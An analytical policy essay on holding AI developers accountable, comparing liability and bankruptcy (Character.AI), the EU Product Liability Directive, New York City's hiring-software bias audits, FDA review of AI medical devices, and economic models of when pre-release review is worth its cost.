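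Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (Character.AI, *An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that the company partly blamed legal costs but said the business would have been unsustainable even without them. In August it was losing $8–9 million a month, largely because its models were expensive to run, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

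Character.AI's bankruptcy matters to people who rely on the right to sue for protection. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that a buyer at the December auction offered $24.7 million in cash for the app and continuing business, including 21 million user accounts. Disney had separately offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. Together, these sums would not cover the debt. Injured people are generally paid after lenders who hold collateral and after the costs of the bankruptcy, so they may get a small fraction of what a court would have awarded.

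Bankruptcy can also free a product's new owner from liability for harm the product has already caused. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) states that the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. If the court agrees, the buyer can run the same chatbots without owing anything for most of the harm they caused under the previous owner, and victims have to seek compensation from the proceeds of the sale.

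Governments have somewhat more power here than families because bankruptcy pauses private lawsuits but does not stop states from enforcing their consumer laws. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, describes a filing by the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia. It recounts a test in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised to keep private whatever the user told it, yet private conversations were among the assets for sale. Jones wanted the court to pause the sale of the models and data until it knew how the company had built them and whether the company had any right to the data.

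It is unclear how much the families lost. They may have received their settlements before the filing, and Google, which settled alongside Character.AI, can afford to pay. People with later claims and no rich co-defendant are in a worse position.

The FTC has had the same problem with Air AI, which sold business opportunities. The proposed order includes an $18 million judgment, but the company and its operators cannot pay it, and the FTC expects to collect $50,000, about 0.3 per cent. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does with cars, but an insurer has to estimate the risk before setting a premium and would want much the same tests as an auditor would.

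### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European claimants will soon have a way to seek compensation that relies less on proving carelessness. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

Under the directive, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use, whether it keeps learning after sale, and any relevant safety requirements. They can apply this general criterion even if no technical standard has been published.

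Software counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or on the developer's servers, and even if the customer pays nothing. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that puts another company's model into its own product can be liable for the whole product, and the model's developer can be liable if the model is defective. Developers also remain responsible for defects that arise later from their updates or from their failure to supply a needed security update.

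The directive then makes defects easier to prove. In the stroke case, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a copy of the conversation and his hospital records.
2. The court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, including logs and test results, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective.
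3. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the man had ignored the same symptoms for a day before he asked.

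Missing standards still matter at the third step. The AI Act's postponed requirements for high-risk systems would have been an obvious source of mandatory safety rules. Until they apply, claimants will have to rely on other safety laws, such as the rules on medical devices. The delay therefore weakens private lawsuits as well as conformity assessments.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader injured her foot, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. The patient would argue that his complaint is about software that works badly, whereas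 the reader's was about an article. This seems the better argument, but no court has yet tested it under the new law.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not cover discrimination, so job applicants who are rejected for discriminatory reasons must rely on other laws. It also does not help claimants collect from a bankrupt developer.

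### Causation, delay and the threat of being sued

Even after proving that the chatbot failed, an injured person must still prove that the failure caused the injury. Suppose the chatbot tells 100 people with strokes to rest, and 45 end up disabled, when 30 would have been disabled even with prompt treatment. The advice caused 15 of the 45 disabilities, but nobody can tell which 15. An American court usually asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and for each of the 45 the probability is only one in three. Under a strict version of that rule, all 45 lose and the developer pays nothing. Some states instead award compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

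The same rule can make a developer pay for harm it did not cause. If 70 people had ended up disabled, the probability that the chatbot was responsible would be 57 per cent for each, and all 70 could win, including the 30 whom it did not harm. Suicide cases are even harder, because courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a person's decision to end their life. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents sued it in August 2025.

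Agencies can act for people who would never sue, but they are small and slow. The FTC can pursue only a few of the many companies that sell AI. It settled the Workado case in four months because the facts were simple and the company did not fight. Its investigation into whether ChatGPT broke consumer protection law began in 2023 and was still open in September 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025). In that time, OpenAI replaced its main model more than once.

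Supporters of liability answer that it works mainly by leading companies to take precautions to avoid being sued. Some evidence supports this. In October 2025, facing a growing number of lawsuits and questions from the FTC, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, and it introduced a system for checking ages. OpenAI launched parental controls about a month after the Raine family sued. The lawsuits probably contributed to these changes, but both companies were also under pressure from politicians and the press, so the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits were decisive.

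The changes were early for other children, but Character.AI's came 20 months after Sewell Setzer's death and a year after his mother sued. The threat of a lawsuit can prevent the first injury only if the company expects to still exist, and to have money, when the case is over. A start-up losing millions of dollars a month has less reason to worry about a verdict three years away than Google does. Nolan reports that the families' lawyers claim Character.AI's founders left Google in 2021 after it refused to release a chatbot they had developed. The claim doesn't establish that Google feared a lawsuit, but a large company with much to lose held back the kind of product that a start-up then released.

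Deception law has the clearest effect in advance, because a company needs evidence for a factual claim when making it. A developer that wants to advertise 95 per cent accuracy has to test first. The other routes give developers less guidance, because a developer cannot easily prepare for a criterion that a jury will apply years later.

Review before release could make that signal stronger. Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which disclosures support independent evaluations, and evaluations support consequences such as liability and regulation. Under BSA's plan, the court in the stroke case would have to rely largely on the developer's own impact assessment. An outsider's test before launch would give the court evidence of how well the chatbot recognised strokes and what the developer knew, from a time when neither the tester nor the company knew who would be hurt.

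## Evidence from hiring software and medical devices

Regulators have tried both kinds of oversight on hiring software and medical devices, which gives some evidence on BSA's sixth premise, that mandatory outside review would cost more than the harm it prevents. New York City requires outside audits of hiring software but tells auditors little beyond which ratio to calculate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, has regulated medical devices under the same basic law since 1976 and can draw on many published standards.

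### The bias audit in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using software to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, no jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial software.

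The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The software described earlier recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women for interview. These selection rates are 30 and 24 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.24/0.30, or 0.80. If the software scores applicants instead of recommending them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Black women.

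| Records | Highest group | Comparison group | Impact ratio | How often chance alone would produce the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's pooled records | 300 of 1,000 men | 240 of 1,000 women | 0.80 | About 1 time in 400 |
| One small employer | 15 of 50 men | 12 of 50 women | 0.80 | About half the time |
| The city's own illustration, software that scores "culture fit" | 12 of 16 Hispanic men | 3 of 12 Asian women | 0.33 | About 1 time in 50 for two groups chosen in advance, but these are the extremes of 14 groups |

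An employer with the results in the last row could keep using the software as long as it published them. According to the city's guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The city could have taken a pass mark from federal guidelines issued in 1978. Under their "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. It is only a rule of thumb, partly because it ignores the number of applicants, as the first two rows of the table show. A low ratio can also be lawful if the employer is selecting for something the job requires, such as the strength to carry a fire hose. The city therefore had reasons not to make 0.8 a legal limit. But it also set no requirement for statistical significance, so a published ratio gives applicants little help in deciding whether to worry.

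*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. Its fairly strict independence rules bar anyone who helped develop the software or has a financial interest in the vendor or employer, but they don't require auditors to show that they are competent.

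Pooling records from different employers can also hide bias. Suppose the software recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at a bank, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at a hospital. At each employer, the ratio of the lower recommendation rate to the higher is 0.6. In the pooled records, the software recommends 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the ratio is 1.00. The city allows both employers to publish the pooled result if they gave their records to the auditor, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs.

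The audit takes place before an employer uses the software, but most of its evidence comes from the software's use on real applicants. The auditor can use test data only when there are too few of their records. An employer buying the software for the first time can rely on other employers' records, so the software may already have been used on those employers' applicants. The law therefore works as ex ante review for the employer but often as ex post oversight of the product.

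### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement of the law began. They found 18 audit reports (about 5 per cent) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3 per cent). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

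Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose a bank gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, the interview 40 and the applicant's experience 20. The software doesn't outweigh the interview, so the bank needs no audit. If the bank moves five points of weight from the interview to the software, it needs one. Outsiders can't see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, reports that the law originally covered most such tools and that its scope changed late in the drafting.

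*Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might believe that its software falls outside the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have had an audit and hidden it. Hiding a bad result can make financial sense. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year, and a published ratio of 0.5 could help rejected applicants bring a lawsuit that costs much more.

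Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most of the software treats the groups similarly, or perhaps employers with worse ratios kept them private. It is impossible to tell from the published audits which explanation is right, and for the same reason the researchers could not tell whether the law had reduced or increased discrimination.

### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcers

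In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

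The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. Researchers had noticed all 32 companies because the companies had published something, so neither review could show how many employers should have published an audit and didn't.

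BSA could cite the difference between finding one problem and finding 17 as proof that reviewers without standards reach incompatible conclusions. The department's commissioner partly supported that view in June 2025. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that a bias audit was an undefined concept when the law passed. She also said that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for that lack of expertise.

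But the Comptroller blamed the staff's failure to use the department's own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. Some of the disputed points, such as whether a company had posted its results properly, can be settled without a technical standard. Even with better standards, the department would probably still have missed many of the problems if its staff had worked the same way.

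The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and Mayuga had said that it received few complaints. But rejected applicants seldom have reason to suspect bias, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. According to Timko and Schmidt, the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* had described the department as having no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allowed it to act without one.

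### What discrimination law has achieved afterwards

Discrimination law applies to hiring software whether or not anyone has audited it. An employer can break the law by treating people differently because of a protected trait (disparate treatment) or, in many cases, by using a neutral-looking method that excludes one group more often than others without a good enough reason (disparate impact).

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, reached its first settlement over hiring software in an unusually easy case. The EEOC alleged in 2022 that iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, had programmed its software to reject older applicants automatically. The cut-offs were 55 for women and 60 for men, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. One applicant discovered this in 2020 by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview.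 The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000 to rejected applicants. The EEOC had counted more than 200 of them, so equal shares would have been less than $1,825 each.

The second application was, in effect, a competent audit. A reviewer could have run the same test before the software went into use and judged the result without an industry standard, because federal law already banned rejecting people for being over 40. But New York's bias audit would probably have missed the fault if the auditor had done only the required calculations, which do not cover age.

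In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, age and disability. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued after employers using Workday's system had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. The court first had to decide whether anyone could sue a vendor that does not itself hire the applicants. It ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but might be liable as its customers' "agent", because employers had plausibly handed over to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) summarises the ruling. New York's law imposes no audit duty on vendors.

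In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join. Workday then argued that federal age law does not let applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts had taken the same position. The judge disagreed, and on 6 July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. She had also let claims under California law proceed in June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday can be liable under that law for its own conduct, even if its customers are not.

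More than three years after Mobley sued, the court had mostly settled who could sue whom and under which laws. It had not decided whether the software discriminates. Other vendors now know from the rulings that they may be held legally responsible for their products, but anyone the software wrongly rejected in 2023 has had no remedy from the case.

One ruling is relevant to BSA's preference for companies' own assessments. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a log of the case, records that on 1 June 2026 the judge let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege protected them. The applicants must therefore try to prove bias without the tests most likely to show it. Privilege would not have kept a published outside audit from them, though the audit would have been of little use to them unless it covered age.

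Government enforcement of these claims has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. Private lawsuits can continue, but they depend on applicants who suspect a problem and lawyers willing to spend years on a case.

### How the FDA reviews AI devices

Most medical devices that use AI analyse scans or other measurements, and their makers need the FDA's permission before selling them. Nearly all have come through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This means that the device has the same intended use and raises no new questions of safety or effectiveness. Software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, for example, might qualify by performing about as well as an older product that does the same. The manufacturer does not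 always have to test its device on new patients. The FDA may have cleared the older product by comparison as well, so a long chain of devices can rest on little clinical evidence.

The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. An intermediate route, De Novo, is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no earlier product to compare them with. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorise IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for eye damage and gives a result without a specialist. The manufacturer tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. Under targets set before the trial, the device had to detect 85 per cent of patients with the disease and correctly clear 82.5 per cent of those without it. It detected about 87 per cent and correctly cleared about 90 per cent.

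Medical device standards are more mature than those for other AI, but they cover manufacturers' processes much better than device performance. ISO 14971 sets out how a manufacturer should manage risks, and IEC 62304 how it should develop and maintain software. Neither specifies what share of strokes software that reads scans must detect. To judge performance, the FDA compares the device with an older one or assesses the manufacturer's evidence for the particular product, as it did with IDx-DR. The FDA has therefore often reviewed devices without waiting for a general pass mark.

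The FDA also has a process for products that change after review. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they could bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The maker of the stroke software might plan to retrain it for a new brand of scanner and release the new version only if it still finds 92 per cent of strokes in a fixed set of scans. Extending the software to chest scans would fall outside the plan and need another review. TechTarget reports that the FDA finalised non-binding guidance on AI devices at the end of 2024 and had approved more than 1,200 such devices by July 2025.

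A change plan replaces a general standard with a criterion that the developer and the regulator agree on for one product. The medical chatbot's developer could do the same by agreeing that no update goes live unless it passes a set of stroke and dosage tests. But a developer can write a useful plan only for changes it can foresee. The chatbot's developer might plan for a better underlying model but not foresee connecting the chatbot to pharmacy records.

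### Recalls of AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent) in 182 recall events, 109 of which involved diagnostic or measurement errors. A recall can mean correcting a device where it is, so a software update may count.

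About 43 per cent of the recall events occurred within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general. Lee and colleagues counted each recall number separately for each device, and one fault can lead to several numbers, so this figure gives extra weight to devices with many recalls. Their estimates for first recalls avoid this problem and show a similar pattern. About 3.4 per cent of devices had a first recall within one year and 8.2 per cent within five, so the first year accounts for around two fifths of the five-year total.

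Lee and colleagues found that devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 per cent range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. If manufacturers recalled 4 in every 100 devices with reported validation, that ratio would imply recalls of about 10 in every 100 devices without it. Dai, a co-author, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. That is less informative than the odds ratio, because many devices that were not recalled had no trial either.

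This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that better testing before clearance would catch some faults. Lee and colleagues could see only the public summaries, which may have left out validation that some manufacturers did. The kind of product may matter too. A scanner with moving parts and a small AI feature can be recalled for a problem unrelated to AI, and its maker may have had little reason to run a trial of the software.

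Company type was even more strongly linked to recalls. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recall events, and their odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. But large companies may also have more customers to notice a fault and more staff to organise a recall. If so, a small company may have no recalls only because nobody has found the faults in its devices.

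Some caution about the numbers is also sensible. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm them, and Dai has collaborated, without payment, with Digital Diagnostics, whose product IDx-DR did have a prospective trial. More importantly, the study covers 60 recalled devices at one point in time, and the estimated effect of missing validation could change if recalls were counted or evidence was classified differently.

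Another study also suggests that the evidence before clearance is weak. Windecker, Baj and Shiri found reports of clinical performance studies for only about half of AI devices at the time of approval, and the details were often too sparse to show how well a device would work elsewhere. Lee and colleagues propose either requiring tests on new patients before clearance or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The second option would let patients use a promising device while its maker collects evidence, and the FDA would not have to rely on complaints alone to learn about failures.

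### What adverse event reports leave out

The FDA depends partly on a database called MAUDE, to which manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports made between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63 per cent. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products were the most dangerous, because their manufacturers may have reported problems more diligently.

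The reports often omit facts an investigator would want. None gave the location of the event, 32 per cent lacked the date, and 73 per cent did not state whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43 per cent for medical devices in general. These gaps matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because software that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients or equipment.

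Even a complete report can be misleading about the cause. The database listed two deaths, but the reports described both as unrelated to the device. In another case, a patient had serious chest pain after a negative heart test, and doctors then found that the result had been wrong. The company classified the event as an injury but traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. Conversely, two reports about a heart monitoring platform described emergency alerts that never reached the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, but the same failure could kill someone if it happened again.

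The database also does not show how many times people used each device, so ten reports might come from a hundred uses or from a million. Similarly, under BSA's plan, regulators would be unable to tell how common failures were if they saw only the documents they requested after something went wrong.

Some AI failures never produce a single event that anyone could report. Suppose software tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and 30 turn out to have it. The software is badly wrong, because if its predictions were accurate, about 80 would have had the disease. But no single patient's result can show this, since a patient with an 80 per cent chance of having the disease may still be healthy. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares the predictions with the outcomes for the whole group.

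Differences between groups go unreported for the same reason. If a skin cancer tool finds 90 of 100 cancers on light skin and 63 of 100 on dark skin, each missed cancer looks like an ordinary error. New York's impact ratio, which was designed to detect such gaps, would be 0.70 here. A hospital could calculate it from its own records once it knew which patients had cancer. Despite its faults, the New York law requires a kind of evidence that the FDA's event reports do not contain.

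### Separating timing from scope, enforcement and standards

The New York experience is weak evidence against review before use, because so few employers visibly had an audit. The law's scope let employers decide whether it applied to them, and the department that enforced it hardly looked for violations. A law with the same exemptions and hotline that required audits a year after launch would probably have produced a similar number of audits.

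How each law is enforced matters more than when the review happens. A device maker has to prove to the FDA that it complies before it can sell its product. In New York, an employer can start using hiring software without showing anyone an audit, and the city has to find out that it did. This costs employers less, but it makes the review before use depend on oversight afterwards. The FDA also faces disputes about which products its rules cover. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that advises doctors, provided they can check the basis for its advice. The difference from New York is that a manufacturer that wrongly assumes its device is exempt risks selling it illegally to hospitals, which may well ask for proof of clearance.

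Missing standards explain only part of New York's trouble with hiring software audits. The impact ratio is the kind of measurable criterion BSA asks for, a precise formula that should give two auditors the same number from the same records. But employers and applicants had no pass mark, and refining the formula could not have supplied one. Auditors also lacked rules on competence and on which records to pool, and published standards could have helped with both.

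Medical devices offer somewhat better evidence on timing because the FDA controls their entry to the market. The early recalls suggest that more testing before clearance might have caught some faults, while later ones show why monitoring has to continue. Healthcare Brew cites a 2025 review which found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before release "frequently" do worse in varied real-world settings.

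Review before release does not, however, explain every advantage that device regulation has over New York's law. The FDA has specialist staff, income from fees and decades of experience, and doctors have professional reasons to report a dangerous device. New York City gave its department a new subject to regulate but no extra money. Better funding or better-informed users might explain much of the difference.

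Nobody in either field has measured how much harm outside review prevented and what it cost, as BSA's sixth premise requires. Recall counts cover devices the FDA let through, but there is no matching count of dangerous products it kept off the market or useful ones it delayed. In New York, nobody knows how many employers use the software the law covers, let alone how many fairer decisions the law produced. The city could get closer to an answer by inspecting the software of a few hundred randomly chosen employers and comparing their later selection rates with those of uninspected employers, much as Duflo and colleagues did with factories in Gujarat.

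## When review before release is worth its cost

Without such measurements, a government deciding whether to require outside review for AI has to reason from what it knows about the risk. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a similar choice between requiring companies by law to take precautions and letting injured people sue them afterwards.

### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four conditions that determine which approach works better.

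- Knowledge of the risk. If a company understands a danger better than the regulator does, liability has an advantage, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company.
- Ability to pay. A company that could never pay for the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it.
- The chance of a lawsuit. Companies also take too little care if their victims are unlikely to sue, perhaps because the victims can't tell who harmed them.
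- Administrative cost. A court examines only companies that have caused harm, whereas a regulator has to check the others too. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that courts can therefore afford to examine each case in more detail.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts two of these conditions into a formula. Suppose a company could cause harm *H*, owns assets worth *y* and expects victims to sue with probability *q*. It will take only as much care as if the harm were *q* times the smaller of *H* and *y*. A chatbot developer that has $20 million in assets, could cause $100 million of harm and has an even chance of being sued behaves as if only $10 million were at stake.

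Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator cannot tell which companies are more dangerous, so it sets one requirement to suit the average company. For example, it might require every medical chatbot to pass 500 test cases, which is too many for one that discusses hay fever and too few for one that suggests drug doses. Regulation therefore does best when companies pose similar risks, or when lawsuits give them little reason to be careful.

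### Why using both can beat either

Shavell finds that combining regulation with liability usually works better than using either alone. The regulator can require 200 test cases from everyone, which spares the developer of the hay fever chatbot some expense, and the threat of lawsuits leads the developer of the dosage chatbot to run more. But regulation adds nothing if lawsuits already make companies fully careful, and liability adds nothing if the threat of lawsuits is so weak that no company would do more than the regulator requires.

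A second argument for combining review before release with oversight afterwards is more relevant to missing standards. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen's *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1987, final version 1990) assumes that companies can pay and that victims always sue, so the only problem is that companies don't know how much care a court will demand. Its example of a technology with this problem is genetic engineering, and AI fits at least as well.

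Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot can test lightly or thoroughly. Thorough testing costs $5 million more but reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $2 million, so society gains a net $3 million.

| | Light testing | Thorough testing |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | $0 | $5 million |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $2 million |
| Chance that a court finds it careless | 50% | 30% |
| Developer's expected cost | $5 million | $5.6 million |
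| Chance that a court finds it careless, once the law requires at least light testing | 100% | 60% |
| Developer's expected cost with that law | $10 million | $6.2 million |

Without the law, the developer saves $600,000 by testing lightly, because a court may well excuse it. The law changes this even though it requires only light testing. Kolstad and colleagues assume that a company subject to a legal minimum expects courts to demand more than that minimum. The developer can therefore rule out lenient courts, which made up half the possibilities. In three fifths of the remaining possibilities, a court would judge even thorough testing careless, but testing thoroughly is still much cheaper overall than testing lightly.

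Kolstad and colleagues reach what they call a startling conclusion, that the legal minimum should usually be lower than the ideal level of care. If they are right, a legislature can start with modest requirements for AI testing without first knowing the right pass mark.

The result has limits. When companies are only slightly unsure what courts require, they tend to be too careful, since a little extra effort greatly reduces their risk of losing a case. A legal minimum then makes this excess care even more wasteful. The model also assumes that regulators make no mistakes and leaves out administrative costs. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, describe the original argument as a conjecture and complete it by adding a premise they consider mild.

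Other economists reach a similar conclusion for injuries that money can't fully repair. D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019), in *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, show that negligence law alone is inefficient when compensation is partial, as it is after a death, and when victims can affect their exposure to the risk. Both conditions hold for a patient who decides whether to ask a chatbot or a doctor about a numb arm.

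### A hiring tool and a frontier model

Shavell's conditions give different answers for different AI products.

| Condition | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | The vendor knows the software and employers hold the results, but they may never have compared groups of applicants | The developer knows the model best, while a government may know more about weapons and hostile states |
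| Can the company pay? | Usually, because each rejected applicant's loss is fairly small | For ordinary injuries, yes; for a catastrophe, probably not |
| Will victims sue? | Rarely, because they seldom suspect bias | Often after a visible injury, but less often if a criminal used the model secretly |
| Cost of checking everyone | Many vendors and employers, but simple tests | Few developers, but long and expensive reviews |

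The main reason to regulate the hiring tool is that so few victims sue, but a regulator could address that after release. It could require vendors to compare selection rates among real applicants every year and report the results. A cheap test with paired applications before sale would catch the crudest faults. A long and expensive review of every tool would be harder to justify, because most of the harm builds up slowly and an employer can stop using biased software.

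The case for review before release is stronger for frontier models because their developers may be unable to pay for the damage. A developer just above Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold could go bankrupt long before paying for a $1 billion catastrophe, as Character.AI did with far smaller debts. Frontier labs are also few enough, roughly five by the Institute for Security and Technology's count, that a regulator could examine each one closely.

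The main argument against regulating frontier models is that an official who understands a model less well than its developer may demand the wrong precautions. But Shavell also considers the case where the regulator knows about a danger and companies don't. Companies that underestimate the danger take even less care, which a rule can correct. For instance, an intelligence agency might know which missing step is holding up a hostile state's weapons programme. It could have a model tested for its ability to help with that step without telling the developer why.

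### A small model of costs and benefits

Shavell's conditions don't show how good a review has to be. A simple calculation can, if a failed review keeps a system off the market. The net value that a review adds is

*p* · *s* · (1 − *r*) · *H* − (1 − *p*) · *f* · *B* − *C*

where *p* is the chance that a system is unacceptable and *s* is the detection rate, the share of unacceptable systems that the review blocks. *H* is the harm an unacceptable system would do, and *r* is the share of that harm that ex post oversight would avert anyway. The false alarm rate *f* is the share of acceptable systems that the review wrongly blocks, *B* is the benefit of an acceptable system, and *C* is the cost of the review.

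Suppose one system in ten is unacceptable, an acceptable one is worth $20 million to the public and a review costs $1 million. A sharp review detects 80 per cent of unacceptable systems and wrongly blocks 5 per cent of acceptable ones. A blunt review detects 40 per cent and wrongly blocks 30 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones for any AI product. The table gives the average value of each system a developer submits, in millions of dollars, and shows in brackets how much the review adds.

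| Harm from an unacceptable system | Release without review | Release after blunt review | Release after sharp review |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 150, and oversight averts none of it | 3.0 | 2.6 (−0.4) | 13.1 (+10.1) |
| *H* = 150, and oversight averts 80 per cent | 15.0 | 9.8 (−5.2) | 15.5 (+0.5) |
| *H* = 300, and oversight averts none of it | −12.0 | −6.4 (+5.6) | 10.1 (+22.1) |

In the first row, the blunt review prevents $6 million of harm but wrongly keeps $5.4 million of benefits from the public, and the cost of the review turns the remaining gain into a small loss. In the second row, even the sharp review is worth only slightly more than it costs, because monitoring and correction would have dealt with most of the harm. An example might be a chatbot that gives poor travel advice, where users complain and the developer fixes it the same day.

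The third row is closer to a frontier model that could cause an irreversible disaster. The blunt review is worth having here because it adds $5.6 million, but releasing the systems that pass still loses $6.4 million on average. Releasing none of them would lose nothing. With stakes this high and only blunt tests available, the better choice is to delay release until reviewers have sharper ones. BSA's argument leads to the opposite result, because BSA treats weak tests as a reason to release without outside review.

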